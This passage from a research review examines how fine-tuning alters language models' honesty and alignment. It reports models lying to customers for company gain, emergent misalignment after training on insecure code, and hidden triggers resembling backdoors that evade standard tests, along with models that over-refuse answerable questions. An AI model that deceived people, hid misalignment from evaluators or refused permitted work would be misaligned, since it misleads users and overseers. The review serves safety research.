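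Their argument treats a language model as a way of compressing its training data. A model that predicts a text well can encode it in fewer bits, and a model of limited size can't fit every dataset perfectly. When a small new dataset disturbs the model, its fit to the earlier datasets gets worse, by amounts inversely proportional to their sizes:

$$|D_{\text{pre}}|\,\Delta_{\text{pre}} \approx |D_{\text{align}}|\,\Delta_{\text{align}}.$$

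Here $|D|$ is the size of a dataset and $\Delta$ is how much further the model's predictions move from it. Ji and colleagues compare the datasets to two springs joined end to end, where the same force stretches the weaker spring more. If pretraining used 10 trillion tokens and alignment 10 billion, the fit to the alignment data would worsen 1,000 times as much as the fit to the pretraining data.

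The derivation depends on strong simplifications. It assumes that the data follow a particular statistical distribution and that the model is trained on all three datasets together. Fine-tuning normally uses only the new data, after the earlier training has finished. The formula is therefore better evidence that such an effect is plausible than that it has the predicted size.

Ji and colleagues also report experiments in which models of several types and sizes behaved as the hypothesis predicts. Performance fell quickly at first and then much more slowly once a model was near its pretrained behaviour, and the effect was stronger in larger models and those with more pretraining data. According to a summary in *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection* (2026), training a model away from alignment consistently gave a lower training error than training it towards alignment.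 Models trained on more good examples started out better but deteriorated faster when fine-tuned on bad ones. This faster deterioration has another possible explanation. A model that has learned good behaviour more thoroughly makes larger errors on the bad examples, so it gets larger updates, which would speed up its decline even without any pull towards its pretrained behaviour.

Some of the results on safeguards fit the hypothesis well. Fine-tuning on harmless data restored knowledge that TAR had suppressed, as if the model were returning to an earlier state. The filtered models had no such knowledge to restore.

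The effects of harmful fine-tuning are harder to explain as a return to pretrained behaviour. The pretrained Mistral-7B had a StrongREJECT score of 0.31, and the post-trained version reached 0.90 after tampering. If tampering had only restored the pretrained behaviour, the score should have been close to 0.31. The attack produced a competent assistant that rarely refuses, which the model had not been at either earlier stage.

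The alignment pretraining results are mixed. The benefit of good examples persisted, which fits the idea that pretraining has a lasting influence. But after post-training, the model that had read about AI behaving badly chose misaligned actions less often than the ordinary model, the opposite of what a simple version of elasticity would predict. Tice and colleagues suggest that early exposure to bad behaviour may make that behaviour easier for post-training to target. The amount of data doesn't explain the results either. The synthetic documents came to about 5.5 billion tokens, not much more than the roughly 4 billion in the main stage of post-training. Adding such documents only in the last tenth of pretraining also gave most of the benefit.

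If elasticity held for benign fine-tuning, evaluators could use the pretrained model's harmfulness score to predict which way a variant was likely to drift. Mistral-7B would be a good test case because its post-trained version started with a higher harmfulness score (0.64) than its pretrained version. If elasticity holds, ordinary fine-tuning should make the post-trained model less harmful, whereas a general weakening of safeguards would make it more harmful. The TamperBench scores can't distinguish between these explanations, because Hossain and colleagues reported the most harmful variant from each search. A fair test would need the average over many ordinary training runs.

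## Honesty rates after fine-tuning

Honesty tests measure at least three different behaviours, whereas refusal tests all measure roughly the same one. Fine-tuning can change one of these honesty behaviours a great deal while barely affecting another.

A model admits ignorance if it says so when a question has no answer or lies outside its knowledge. Testers usually mix answerable and unanswerable questions and record which ones the model declines. Ren and colleagues' MASK benchmark measures whether a model contradicts its own belief under pressure. A model deceives another party for gain if it tells them something it has shown it knows to be false, and the falsehood benefits the model or the company that deployed it.

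A model can do well on one of these behaviours and badly on another. A model that invents an answer to an unanswerable question has failed to admit ignorance, but MASK will not count the answer as a lie if the model gives it both with and without pressure. A model that answers "I don't know" to everything never lies, but it is useless. A customer-service agent might admit that it can't answer a history question and still lie to a customer to avoid paying a refund.

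### Bad advice in ordinary training data

In *LLMs Deceive Unintentionally*, a study of emergent misalignment, Hu, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested whether training on bad advice makes models lie more about other subjects. They fine-tuned three open models on answers from fields such as finance, medicine and coding. Each dataset had a sound, a subtly wrong and a severely wrong version. The table gives honesty scores after training on financial advice, measured on the part of MASK where the prompt supplies the relevant facts.

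| Training data | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen3-32B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 47.8% | 58.8% | 32.1% |
| Sound advice | 49.3% | 64.2% | 39.1% |
| Subtly wrong advice | 21.2% | 24.1% | 20.8% |
| Severely wrong advice | 15.0% | 18.3% | 12.8% |

Wrong advice cut the score by at least a third in every model, while sound advice raised it.

A company's data is more likely to contain a few bad examples than to consist entirely of them, so Hu and colleagues mixed wrong medical advice into 10,000 everyday instructions from the Alpaca collection. With 1% bad examples, Qwen2.5-7B's score fell by about a quarter, which would take it from 58.8% to about 44%. Llama-3.1-8B's score was 18% lower than the original model's with 10% bad examples, and the fall exceeded a quarter only with 20%.

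Fine-tuning on everyday instructions alone raised Llama's honesty score from 47.8% to 62.8%. With 1% bad examples, the score was 50.4%, a fifth lower than without them but slightly higher than the original model's. The paper's text reports an 8% fall, which doesn't match its table. Comparing the two fine-tuned versions isolates the effect of the bad examples. To judge whether the original result persists, the right comparison is with the original model, and by that standard Llama's score held.

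Results differed on other parts of MASK. Fine-tuning on the same everyday instructions, with no bad examples, cut Llama's honesty about statistics from 70.8% to 29.2%. After training on severely wrong medical advice, Qwen2.5-7B's honesty score fell to 32.5% on provided facts but rose from 44.1% to 98.4% on requests for disinformation. That rise may simply reflect more evasive replies, which MASK counts as honest.

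Hu and colleagues also used DeceptionBench, a set of 180 questions on which testers compare a model's written reasoning with its final answer. They conclude that Qwen2.5-7B became more deceptive with only 2% bad examples in the fine-tuning data, and Llama-3.1-8B with about 30%. The evidence for both thresholds is weak. Qwen's rise from 18.9% to 22.8% is a difference of seven questions. With a different set of everyday instructions, its rate was about 25% both with no bad examples and with 50%. Llama's rate rose from 25.7% to 30.6% with 30% bad examples, but was only 26.7% with 50%. The MASK scores are better evidence that Llama was harder to change.

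The dishonest variants' scores for general knowledge, mathematics and coding stayed close to those of variants trained without bad examples. A utility limit would therefore not have excluded them, and a company that tested only ability would not have noticed the dishonesty.

### Admitting ignorance

Fine-tuning on error-free data can still stop a model from admitting ignorance. In *Fine-Tuned LLMs Know They Don't Know*, Shi, Wang and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B on HotpotQA, a collection of factual questions with correct answers. Afterwards the model was much more likely to make up an answer to a question with a false premise.

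Shi and colleagues tested whether the variant could no longer distinguish questions it could answer from those it couldn't, or had only stopped admitting ignorance. They trained a probe, a simple classifier that takes a model's activations as input, to separate answerable from unanswerable questions in the original model. The probe still separated them well when applied to the variant, so fine-tuning had left the information in place. They then trained the variant on examples of admitting ignorance, and the behaviour recovered substantially after about 60 weight updates, which seems too few to teach a model the limits of its knowledge from scratch.

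The recovery is less impressive than it sounds, because of how they scored it. Their main measure is

$$F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P+R},$$

where $P$ is the share of the model's refusals that were warranted and $R$ is the share of unanswerable questions that it refused. If half the questions are unanswerable, a model that refuses every question has $P = 0.5$ and $R = 1$, and scores 67%. On the false-premise questions, a full course of the same training raised the variant's score from 56.5% to 68.6%, barely above that level. Meanwhile the gap between its refusal rates on unanswerable and answerable questions shrank from 23.3 to 20.9 points. On this test, much of what came back was a readiness to decline any question.

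Shi and colleagues' own repair method returns about a fifth of the weights to their original values and corrects them to fit the rest. Averaged over five tests, it raised the gap in refusal rates from 31.1 to 42.6 points, compared with 33.4 after the retraining. That fits their view that fine-tuning had suppressed the behaviour without destroying what it depends on. The probe results also fit this view and don't depend on counting refusals. But a probe can pick up information that the model doesn't use, and questions with false premises may be recognisable from their wording alone.

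Other models show the same trade-off. *DeclineCraft* (2026) reports that fine-tuning raised the share of unanswerable questions that one 3-billion-parameter model correctly declined from 35.7% to 89.3%. But the fine-tuned model attempted only 43.6% of answerable questions, compared with at least 78.7% before. Its accuracy on the questions it attempted hardly changed, so it had become more cautious but not much better at judging what it knew. Developers' own training can have the opposite effect. *AbstentionBench* (2025) found that a model built on Llama 3.1 got worse at declining after reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers. A model's published rate of admitting ignorance is therefore a poor predictor of its variants' rates, even when nobody meant to make them less honest.

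### Lying to a customer

*Knowledge-Verified Emergent Deception in LLM Agents Under Conflicting Incentives* (2026) introduces KnownLieBench, a test in which a model works as a customer-service agent. In 64 of its 112 cases, the customer is owed something, such as a refund to their card. Before the conversation, the model answers a neutral question about what the customer is owed, and a case counts only if the model answers correctly. The model then receives a private note saying, for example, that refunds will count against its performance record. The note never tells it to lie. A second model plays the customer, and a third checks the agent's messages for false claims.

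Of 18 models, GPT-5.5 never lied under this incentive, while DeepSeek-V4-Pro lied in over half the cases. Without the incentive, none of the 16 models with published control rates made false claims in more than 2.1% of cases, so mistakes and ignorance explain few of the lies.

The researchers then trained two open models in each direction. Their methods included supervised training on the model's own best-scoring conversations and preference training on pairs of better and worse conversations. The Llama-3.1-8B results below come from training with a reward based on whether the conversation ended as the company or the customer would want. Brackets give 95% intervals for the change in percentage points.

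| Training | Llama-3.1-8B, share of cases with a lie | Qwen3.5-27B, share of cases with a lie |
|---|---|---|
| Company's interest, supervised | 51% → 52% (−8 to +9) | 21% → 23% (−15 to +18) |
| Company's interest, preference | 51% → 50% (−8 to +8) | 21% → 25% (−15 to +23) |
| Customer's interest, supervised | 51% → 40% (−18 to −3) | 21% → 18% (−19 to +14) |
| Customer's interest, preference | 51% → 45% (−14 to +2) | 21% → 17% (−20 to +12) |

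The small change from 21% to between 17% and 25% was measured only on Qwen3.5-27B and only with these two methods. The intervals are so wide that the true rate after preference training in the company's interest could plausibly be anywhere from 6% to 44%. The only clear change in the larger test on Llama was an 11-point fall after supervised training in the customer's interest. Reinforcement learning, which the researchers tried only on Llama, moved the rate by two points in either direction after 50 updates.

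A model's rate of lying can also stay the same while its lies become more effective. When the researchers instead trained Llama on conversations selected by whether they contained a lie, its rate of lying didn't clearly change, but in conversations without the incentive, the share of its lies that succeeded rose from 41% to about 77%. This happened whether the selection favoured lying or honesty, so learning from these conversations probably mattered more than the direction of the reward. The estimate is rough, with intervals ranging from a rise of 11 points to one of over 60.

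### Why the results differ

All three studies used Llama-3.1-8B, so differences between models can't fully explain why their results differ. Training on bad financial advice cut the model's score on the MASK honesty benchmark by more than two thirds, and training on ordinary questions stopped it from admitting ignorance. Training it to act in a company's interest barely changed how often it lied to customers.

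The choice of measure accounts for some of this. A model fails a MASK question if it makes a single false statement. In KnownLieBench, the agent holds a conversation of up to ten turns, uses software tools and deals with a customer who may check its claims. Fine-tuning can disrupt a model's habit of admitting ignorance even more easily, because every example in a question-answering dataset shows the model giving an answer.

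The training signals also differed in how directly they taught the behaviour. Every bad example in Hu and colleagues' data contained a wrong answer for the model to imitate. KnownLieBench's outcome reward favoured conversations that ended the company's way, but an agent can deny a refund without saying anything false. Before training, only 10% of Llama's conversations ended as the company wanted, while 49% ended with the customer getting what they were owed, so the model had far fewer examples to learn from when trained towards dishonesty. The supervised method also trained the model on its own conversations, and a model probably changes little when it learns from text it was already likely to write.

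Even two rewards that look equivalent at the start can have opposite effects. In Bottman and Oblomkov (2026), in *Honesty Is a Race*, a 3-billion-parameter model had to say whether a conclusion followed from a set of rules. It earned a payment $b$ for claiming without a valid proof that the conclusion followed, even if the claim was false. For correctly saying that it didn't follow, the model earned $r$, but only if it also listed everything that did follow and a program accepted the list. If the program accepts a share $p$ of its lists, honesty pays better on average when

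$$\frac{pr}{b} > 1.$$

Bottman and Oblomkov set this ratio slightly below 1, at 0.95, and compared the checked reward with a lottery that gave $r$ at random, with probability equal to the starting model's success rate. Under the lottery, honesty collapsed in all four runs. Under the checked reward, it fell at first, then recovered to between 68% and 85% in all four. Only the checked reward reinforced better lists, and as the model's lists improved, honesty came to earn more reward than dishonesty.

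In another of their comparisons, two versions of one model were 94.2% and 96.5% honest before being trained with the same reward on a harder version of the task. The first ended at 20–47% over three runs. The second, which had already been trained with a reward for valid proofs and lists, ended at 78–82%. The starting rates alone gave almost no reason to expect different results.

As in Shi and colleagues' work, the models that collapsed retained the relevant information. A probe fitted before training still distinguished conclusions that followed from those that didn't, although its original threshold now misclassified many of them. The tasks were artificial and the models small, so these results are weak evidence of how often a commercial agent would lie. But they show that reinforcement learning can lower an honesty rate from nearly 100% to nearly zero, so the two-point shifts in KnownLieBench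 seem more likely to result from the particular reward and amount of training used there.

### Honest answers under noise

Some evidence suggests that honest answers are more stable than deceptive ones. In *Think Before You Lie*, Yuan, Ghandeharioun and colleagues (2026) asked models to recommend either an honest or a deceptive option in everyday dilemmas where honesty had a downside, such as losing a raise by admitting that a colleague did the work. They then reworded the dilemma, sampled the answer again, or added random noise to the activations. All three methods reversed deceptive answers more often than honest ones.

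In resampling, a simple preference for honesty could produce this pattern. Suppose a model has an 80% chance of choosing honesty in every dilemma. A second answer will then reverse a deceptive first answer 80% of the time, but an honest one only 20% of the time. This would happen even if deception were not fragile, and a variant that chose deception 80% of the time would show the opposite pattern.

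This argument applies less easily to other evidence from Yuan and colleagues. They took pairs of activations that led to the same answer and moved step by step from one to the other. In Gemma-3-12B, the probability of the answer dropped below one half somewhere along 31 of 192 paths between deceptive answers, and along none of the 192 between honest ones. They infer that honest answers occupy a larger and more connected region of the model's activations.

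Even so, stability of this sort doesn't imply stability under training. Let $g$ be the direction in a model's activations that most increases its preference for deception. A small change of length $\ell$ in that direction raises the preference by $\ell\lVert g\rVert$. A change of the same length in a random direction typically moves it up or down by only

$$\frac{\ell\lVert g\rVert}{\sqrt{d}},$$

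where $d$ is the number of activations. With 4,096 activations, the chosen direction is 64 times as effective. Training is a search for effective directions, though among the weights, and it repeats the step many times. It can also change the regions themselves, whereas Yuan and colleagues kept the weights fixed throughout.

Deliberate changes to activations can have large effects on honesty. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) raised the MASK honesty score of Llama-3.3-70B from 53.6% to 81.2% by pushing its activations in a direction associated with honesty. Although this experiment raised honesty rather than lowering it, it shows that a deliberate change can move the score much further than noise can.

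Fine-tuning may also make a model more confident in its deceptive answers. *Confidently Deceptive* (2026) compared Qwen3-32B with a variant trained on unethical choices. On the 38 MASK questions that both models answered deceptively, 8% of the original's answers had a confidence of at least 0.85, compared with 37% of the variant's. The sample is small, and high confidence isn't the same as resistance to noise, but the result suggests that deception that is fragile in an original model may not be fragile in its variants.

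### Judging a small shift

A deception rate should count as persisting within ten percentage points only if the whole interval for its increase lies below ten. Llama-3.1-8B meets that standard after either kind of outcome-based training in the company's interest. Qwen3.5-27B doesn't, since its intervals extend to increases of 18 and 23 points, and its rate appears stable mostly because there is too little data.

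Llama's result is more informative, but it covers only a few variants, and the attempt to change the model's behavior was probably weak. The researchers didn't adjust the training settings to get a larger effect, and they warn that the lack of change doesn't prove other training would fail too. When instructed to lie, Llama-3.1-8B did so in 94–98% of cases and Qwen3.5-27B in 91%. Training therefore only has to make a model lie without being told to, which is likely to be easier than teaching it a new skill.

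A small change in the average lying rate can hide a large change in one area. *Compromising Honesty and Harmlessness in Language Models via Deception Attacks* (2025) describes fine-tuning intended to make a model deceptive on one subject and accurate on everything else. KnownLieBench averages over eight areas of customer service, so if training raised the lying rate from 21% to 80% in one area and left the others unchanged, the average would rise by only about seven points.

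If adversarial fine-tuning barely changes how often a model lies, the model's honesty may be robust, or the fine-tuning may have been too weak. To tell which, researchers could first show that the same method and amount of training removes another behaviour, such as refusal, from the same model. They could then use it to train the model to deceive, searching for effective settings and reporting each area separately. If the rate of lying still rose by no more than a few percentage points, with confidence intervals narrow enough to rule out a much larger rise, there would be a reasonable case that the model's honesty resists training of that strength.

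## Narrow training that changes behaviour broadly

The models that Hu and colleagues trained on bad financial advice also became less honest about other subjects. This is an example of emergent misalignment, broad misbehaviour that appears after training on a narrow set of flawed examples. Betley and colleagues discovered it in 2025 when they trained GPT-4o and several other models to write insecure code (*Emergent Misalignment*).

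Betley and colleagues trained models on 6,000 requests for help with Python programming. Each reply supplied code with a security flaw that the user hadn't asked for, and gave no warning. They then asked the trained models questions unrelated to programming, such as how to make money quickly. *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) lists praise for Nazis, lies about facts and dangerous medical advice among the results.

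A judge model scored each answer from 0 to 100 for alignment and for coherence, and coherent answers with an alignment score below 30 counted as misaligned. GPT-4o's misalignment rate was 20% on eight questions and 6% on a separate set of 48. Schreiber and Goldstein (2026), in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, point out that Betley and colleagues chose the eight after seeing that they produced interesting answers, but fixed the 48 in advance. The 6% figure is therefore the better estimate of how often the model misbehaved on questions of this general kind.

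Two control runs narrowed down the cause. One used secure code in the replies to the same requests. The other kept the insecure code but changed the requests so that users gave a legitimate reason for wanting it, such as teaching a security class. Neither run made the model broadly misaligned. Betley and colleagues suggested that the effect depends on what the examples imply about the assistant's intentions, since supplying flawed code to a teacher who wants it implies no malice.

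Dubiński and colleagues later found some misalignment in a model trained on the second control's classroom data. After this training, GPT-4.1 gave almost no misaligned answers to the ordinary questions, but 7.1% of its answers were misaligned when the questions came with a similar classroom framing. GPT-4o's rate with that framing was only 0.3%.

No training example resembled the questions whose answers changed, which makes it hard to tell which earlier evaluation results still hold. Harmful fine-tuning uses harmful requests, so anyone who reads the data can guess that refusal needs re-testing. But a developer who saw only programming examples would probably re-test the model's code and assume that its other evaluation results still held.

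### A stable refusal rate beside large changes

Schreiber and Goldstein repeated the GPT-4o experiment with a wider set of tests. Higher scores are better on all of them.

| Test | Original GPT-4o | After secure code | After insecure code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deception (accuracy) | 51.4% | 50.0% | 26.9% |
| TruthfulQA (accuracy) | 75.5% | 83.0% | 63.5% |
| Machiavelli (safety score) | 84.6% | 80.8% | 66.9% |
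| Their own alignment benchmark | 91.8% | 90.4% | 77.0% |
| StrongREJECT prompts (refusal rate) | 99.0% | 99.0% | 98.1% |

The refusal rate fell by less than one percentage point, while the score on the deception test almost halved. An evaluator who checked only refusals would have concluded that the variant was as safe as the original. Harmful fine-tuning mainly makes a model comply with bad requests, but this variant still declined those requests and gave bad answers to harmless ones.

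On TruthfulQA, the insecure-code variant scored 12 points below the original model and 19.5 points below the secure-code variant. The second gap is larger because training on secure code raised the score. The 19.5-point gap measures the effect of the flaws in the code, while the 12-point gap is the error from using the original model's score to predict the insecure-code variant's.

The new run confirmed the effect but found it to be smaller. On the original eight questions, 7.5% of the variant's answers were misaligned, compared with 20% in the first study and 0.2% for the secure-code control. The gap between the variant and the control also varied a lot by question. The variant scored 32 points lower for alignment when asked for its one wish, but only two points lower when answering a message from someone who had had enough of their husband.

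### The persona explanation

In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) looked for what had changed inside GPT-4o. They first reproduced the result and extended it to wrong advice in eight fields, including health, law, car maintenance and mathematics. Training on wrong advice in any of these fields made the model broadly misaligned, while training on correct advice did not. Wrong advice had the same effect on a version of GPT-4o that had never learned to refuse harmful requests, so the effect cannot simply be a loss of safety training.

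They then used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a model's activations down into features, each with its own direction. Theirs had 2.1 million features. For each one, they measured how much more active it was after fine-tuning:

$$\Delta a_i = \frac{1}{|E|}\sum_{x \in E}\big[a_i(\theta', x) - a_i(\theta, x)\big].$$

Here $a_i(\theta, x)$ is the activity of feature $i$ when model $\theta$ processes prompt $x$, $\theta'$ is the fine-tuned variant, and $E$ is a set of 44 test prompts. A rise in activity might be only a side effect of the misbehaviour. To find out which features could cause misbehaviour, Wang and colleagues took 1,000 of the features whose activity had risen most, added each feature's direction to the original model's activations, and checked whether its answers became misaligned. They also subtracted directions from the misaligned variants' activations.

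The feature with the strongest effect responds to quotations from morally questionable characters in ordinary text and to role-play jailbreaks. Wang and colleagues call it the "toxic persona" feature. Adding it made the original GPT-4o misaligned, and subtracting it suppressed misalignment in the variants. Its rise after fine-tuning also distinguished every misaligned model they examined from every aligned one.

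OpenAI's *Toward understanding and preventing misalignment generalization* (2025) explains the broad change in behaviour in terms of personas, which it describes as types of people that a model can act like. The model learns these personas in pretraining, from text by and about many kinds of people. Fine-tuning on bad advice strengthens a persona that gives bad advice, because this makes the model more likely to produce the advice in the training data. The same persona is also associated with crime, cruelty and contempt, so the model takes on those behaviours too.

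This leaves open why training doesn't produce a narrower solution, such as a model that writes insecure code but otherwise behaves as before. According to *Follow the Gradient* (2026), Soligo and colleagues found that different misaligned variants converge on a shared internal representation of general misalignment. They argue that this broad solution is more stable and fits the training data better than the narrow one.

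Reinforcement learning provides further evidence that the persona exists before fine-tuning. Wang and colleagues rewarded the reasoning model o3-mini for wrong answers, and it too became broadly misaligned. A reward is a single number and carries far less information than a written example, so it probably strengthened something already in the model. In its written reasoning, the model sometimes described itself as having another persona, such as a "bad boy".

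Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) later found similar features in four open models, in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*. Strengthening single features produced misalignment rates of up to 62% in aligned models, and weakening them brought misaligned models almost back to their starting rates. When they searched a million web documents for text that activates these features, they found recurring stories about villains and domination. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) extracted its persona directions before any misaligned variant existed and compared their effects with those of random directions. The comparison matters because *The Rogue Scalpel* had found that even random changes to activations can make a model comply with harmful requests.

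A single shared persona is too simple an explanation. Most of the other features that strongly affected misalignment in GPT-4o concerned sarcasm, satire or fiction. Strengthening the toxic persona feature made the model recommend illegal acts more often but did not increase factual errors, whereas strengthening a satire feature did. Different training sets also activated different mixtures of features. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues, 2026) describes the cause as contested. Some researchers emphasise the intentions implied by the data, and others emphasise the training process. These explanations are based on different models and data, so they are hard to test against one another.

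### How easily further training reverses the effect

Wang and colleagues took the GPT-4o variant trained on insecure code and retrained it on secure code. About 120 examples reduced its misalignment rate to 0.1%. A similar amount of correct health advice reduced it to 0.5%, but the variant retrained on health advice was more likely to keep writing insecure code than the one retrained on secure code.

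This fits the persona account, since weakening one feature would improve many behaviours at once. But it is not strong evidence for that account in particular, because a little training can reverse other changes too. For example, six weight updates undid most of Llama 2's refusals. Some forms of misbehaviour also hadn't returned to their original levels after 180 updates.

A low rate of misaligned answers after retraining can also be misleading. Dubiński and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on insecure code, then on 10,000 examples of helpful, harmless conversation, after which it gave almost no misaligned answers to the standard questions. When they told it to format its answers as a Python string, which made the prompts look more like the insecure-code data, 0.41% of its answers were misaligned, compared with none of the original model's.

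The gap was much larger when a single training run mixed the two kinds of data. With 90% insecure code and 10% ordinary conversation, GPT-4o's rate of misaligned answers stayed below 0.4% on the standard questions and reached 25.0% with the formatting instruction. In another experiment, a fifth of the training examples were fish recipes with a poisonous ingredient, and the rest were harmless recipes without fish. The resulting model never gave a misaligned answer to a remark about being bored on a road trip, but 8.7% of its answers were misaligned when the trip was a fishing trip.

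These triggers work like the secret words that Qi and colleagues trained into GPT-3.5 Turbo, but nobody planted these triggers to fool a test. An evaluator can look for them by adding features of the fine-tuning data to the test prompts, if the variant's maker discloses that data.

### Model size and the length of training

The first study suggested a general hazard of fine-tuning. To test how general it is, Schreiber and Goldstein trained 12 open models of 4 to 671 billion parameters separately on the insecure code and on secure code. They wrote 240 unfinished sentences on subjects such as power, violence and deception, had each model complete every sentence three times, and used a judge to rate the completions from 0 to 10. A model counted as emergently misaligned if its insecure-code variant scored significantly worse than its secure-code variant. Across all tests, training runs and saved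 versions, they evaluated more than a million responses.

Only DeepSeek-V3.1, with 671 billion parameters, and Qwen3-235B showed the effect in both training runs. DeepSeek's variants scored 3.1 and 4.4 points lower than the controls, and Qwen's scored 1.0 and 1.2 points lower. Three other models showed the effect in only one run. One of them was the pretrained version of DeepSeek-V3.1, which is the same size as the post-trained version, so size can't be the only factor.

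The correlation between model size and the strength of the effect was 0.67, including GPT-4o, whose size is an outside estimate. The correlation depends on a few models above 200 billion parameters, and Schreiber and Goldstein acknowledge that differences between model families could explain it. Still, the result matters for today's leading models, which are larger than any of these. Testing a small model from the same family could falsely reassure a developer.

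Schreiber and Goldstein also saved each model at intervals during training. In the runs where misalignment appeared, it usually came after the model had learned most of the task. The last saved version that wasn't significantly less aligned than its secure-code counterpart had learned 93% of the task on average, and at least 90% in five of seven cases. OpenAI's service didn't give them intermediate versions of GPT-4o, but training it at a much lower learning rate removed 76.5% of the difference in alignment and kept 97.7% of the task performance.

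These figures probably make early stopping look somewhat safer than it is. The lack of a significant difference doesn't show that a version is unchanged, and choosing the latest of several versions to pass favours those that passed by luck. Stopping early may also hide misalignment without preventing it. When system prompts told the early-stopped version of Qwen3-235B to be malicious or evil, or mentioned insecure code, it gave misaligned answers 43–48% of the time, compared with 52–53% for the fully trained version and 21–27% for the secure-code control. DeepSeek's early-stopped version was much closer to its control under the "evil" prompt.

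Whether early stopping can prevent misalignment also depends on the training data. When Schreiber and Goldstein used reckless medical advice, all 12 models became significantly misaligned, and none could learn 90% of the task before that happened. The models learned some of this misalignment directly, because several test sentences concerned human safety. However, *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (2026) found a similar pattern after training a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model on risky financial advice. Misalignment generally increased as the model fitted the data more closely, and changing the learning schedule did not produce a model that learned the advice without becoming misaligned. The finding that only very large models are consistently affected therefore applies to insecure code, not to flawed data in general.

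A model's original alignment score did little to predict whether it would be affected. Models with higher starting scores lost more during training on insecure code (correlation −0.60), but they also had more room to drop. The effect of the flawed code itself, measured as the difference between the insecure-code and secure-code variants, had almost no relationship with the starting score (correlation −0.15, not statistically significant).

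### Eight behaviours measured separately

A single misalignment rate can rise because a model has become malicious, has become less competent, or has started answering questions it used to refuse. Domingues and colleagues designed the EMERGE benchmark to separate these possibilities. It has 3,202 test items covering eight behaviours: abusive content, anti-human sentiment, help with weapons of mass destruction, other dangerous content, deception, discrimination, hallucination and sycophancy.

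They fine-tuned eight open models on each of 13 flawed datasets. Twelve of the datasets had a matched benign control with the same prompts and good answers. Before testing a variant, they removed items on the subject of its training data, so that bad medical advice from a model trained to give it would not count as emergent. They measured general ability, coherence and refusal separately. Each behaviour's score is the rise in its rate as a share of the largest rise possible:

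$$\Delta_b = \frac{r_b(\theta') - r_b(\theta)}{1 - r_b(\theta)}.$$

A score of 0 means no change, and 1 means the variant always shows the behaviour. The scaling can make a modest change look large when the original rate is high. Gemma-4-31B scored 0.43 for deception, but its original rate was 70%, so the rise was about 12 percentage points.

The average score across all behaviours was 0.233 after training on flawed data and −0.023 for the matched controls. Since the two groups differed mainly in the quality of the answers they learned from, fine-tuning alone can't explain the result. Lost ability explains little of it, because the flawed datasets lowered ability scores by only 1.4 points on average. A change in refusals doesn't explain much of it either, since no model's average refusal rate moved by more than 6.3 points. Like GPT-4o after training on insecure code, these models misbehaved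 far more but refused about as often as before.

Ability may still matter for individual models. Ministral-3-14B had by far the highest average score, 0.565, and also lost 6.7 points of ability. Its share of coherent answers fell by 23 percentage points. The benchmark scores only coherent answers, so the model's result is based on a smaller and possibly unusual selection of them.

After training on insecure code, the dataset that started this line of research, the eight models had an average misalignment rate of 0.00 on the first study's eight questions, but their average discrimination score rose by 0.18. Those questions can therefore miss a change. The largest of the models has 70 billion parameters, so the 0.00 rate agrees with Schreiber and Goldstein's finding that insecure code reliably affects only much larger models. Ordinary code training may be responsible for part of the shift in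 Ministral-3-14B, whose average score rose by 0.275 after training on secure code, more than three times as much as for any other control.

The eight old questions measure the overall amount of change fairly well. Across the 104 variants, the rate on these questions had a correlation of 0.84 with the average EMERGE score. The questions are much worse at showing which behaviours changed. Among pairs of variants with identical rates on them, 68% differed by more than 0.20 on at least one behaviour, most often deception.

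The two 2026 studies disagree about whether model size is related to misalignment. Domingues and colleagues found no clear relationship, and one of their smaller models was the most affected. For insecure code, this may be because they tested no model above 200 billion parameters. That explanation works less well for flawed advice, where Schreiber and Goldstein found a correlation of 0.90 between size and misalignment after training on flawed medical advice. Domingues and colleagues averaged over 13 datasets and trained each variant only once, while three of Schreiber and Goldstein's models gave different results in two runs. Neither study gives a reliable way to predict how strongly a particular model will be affected.

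### Original rates as predictors

EMERGE can be used to check directly how well an original model's rates predict those of its variants. The table gives the original rates for two behaviours and the average rise across the 13 flawed datasets, in percentage points. The anti-human sentiment items test whether a model endorses statements such as those in favour of AI escaping human oversight.

| Model | Anti-human sentiment, original | Average rise | Abusive content, original | Average rise |
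|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ministral-3-14B | 0.0% | 46.2 | 1.8% | 63.3 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 0.0% | 35.4 | 0.5% | 30.9 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 0.6% | 25.3 | 0.5% | 16.1 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.0% | 24.4 | 0.9% | 18.9 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 0.1% | 24.1 | 0.2% | 17.3 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.0% | 23.5 | 0.9% | 17.6 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 0.0% | 6.6 | 5.4% | 4.3 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 0.0% | 0.0 | 0.2% | 0.0 |

All eight models started with almost no anti-human sentiment, but their average rises ranged from zero to 46 points. Gemma-4-31B had the highest original rate of abusive content but the second-smallest rise. The original rates predict the benign controls much better, since the average control score for both behaviours was within 0.002 of zero. For these two behaviours, knowing whether the training answers are flawed is therefore more useful than knowing the original rate more precisely.

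Even the lack of change in Qwen3.8-27B is hard to interpret. The model has an unusual architecture, and LoRA adjusted the attention weights in only 16 of its 64 layers. Domingues and colleagues suggest that the training may have had less influence on it than on the other models. Full fine-tuning on the same data would help show whether the model is resistant or the method was too weak.

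## How reliable the scores of a fine-tuned model are

Checking a prediction about a fine-tuned variant requires measuring it, and the measurement can be wrong. Scores vary by chance between runs, automated judges sometimes score the variant's outputs incorrectly, and its behavior may have changed only on inputs the test leaves out.

### Chance differences between training runs

Fine-tuning involves random choices, such as the order in which the model sees the examples. Developers fix these choices with a number called a random seed, which they usually treat as unimportant. In *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, Fraser and colleagues at the National Research Council Canada tested how much the seed matters. They trained small Llama and Mistral models on versions of Alpaca and Dolly that contain no safety-related questions. For each model and dataset, they trained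 five times, changing only the seed, and saved the model after each of five passes through the data.

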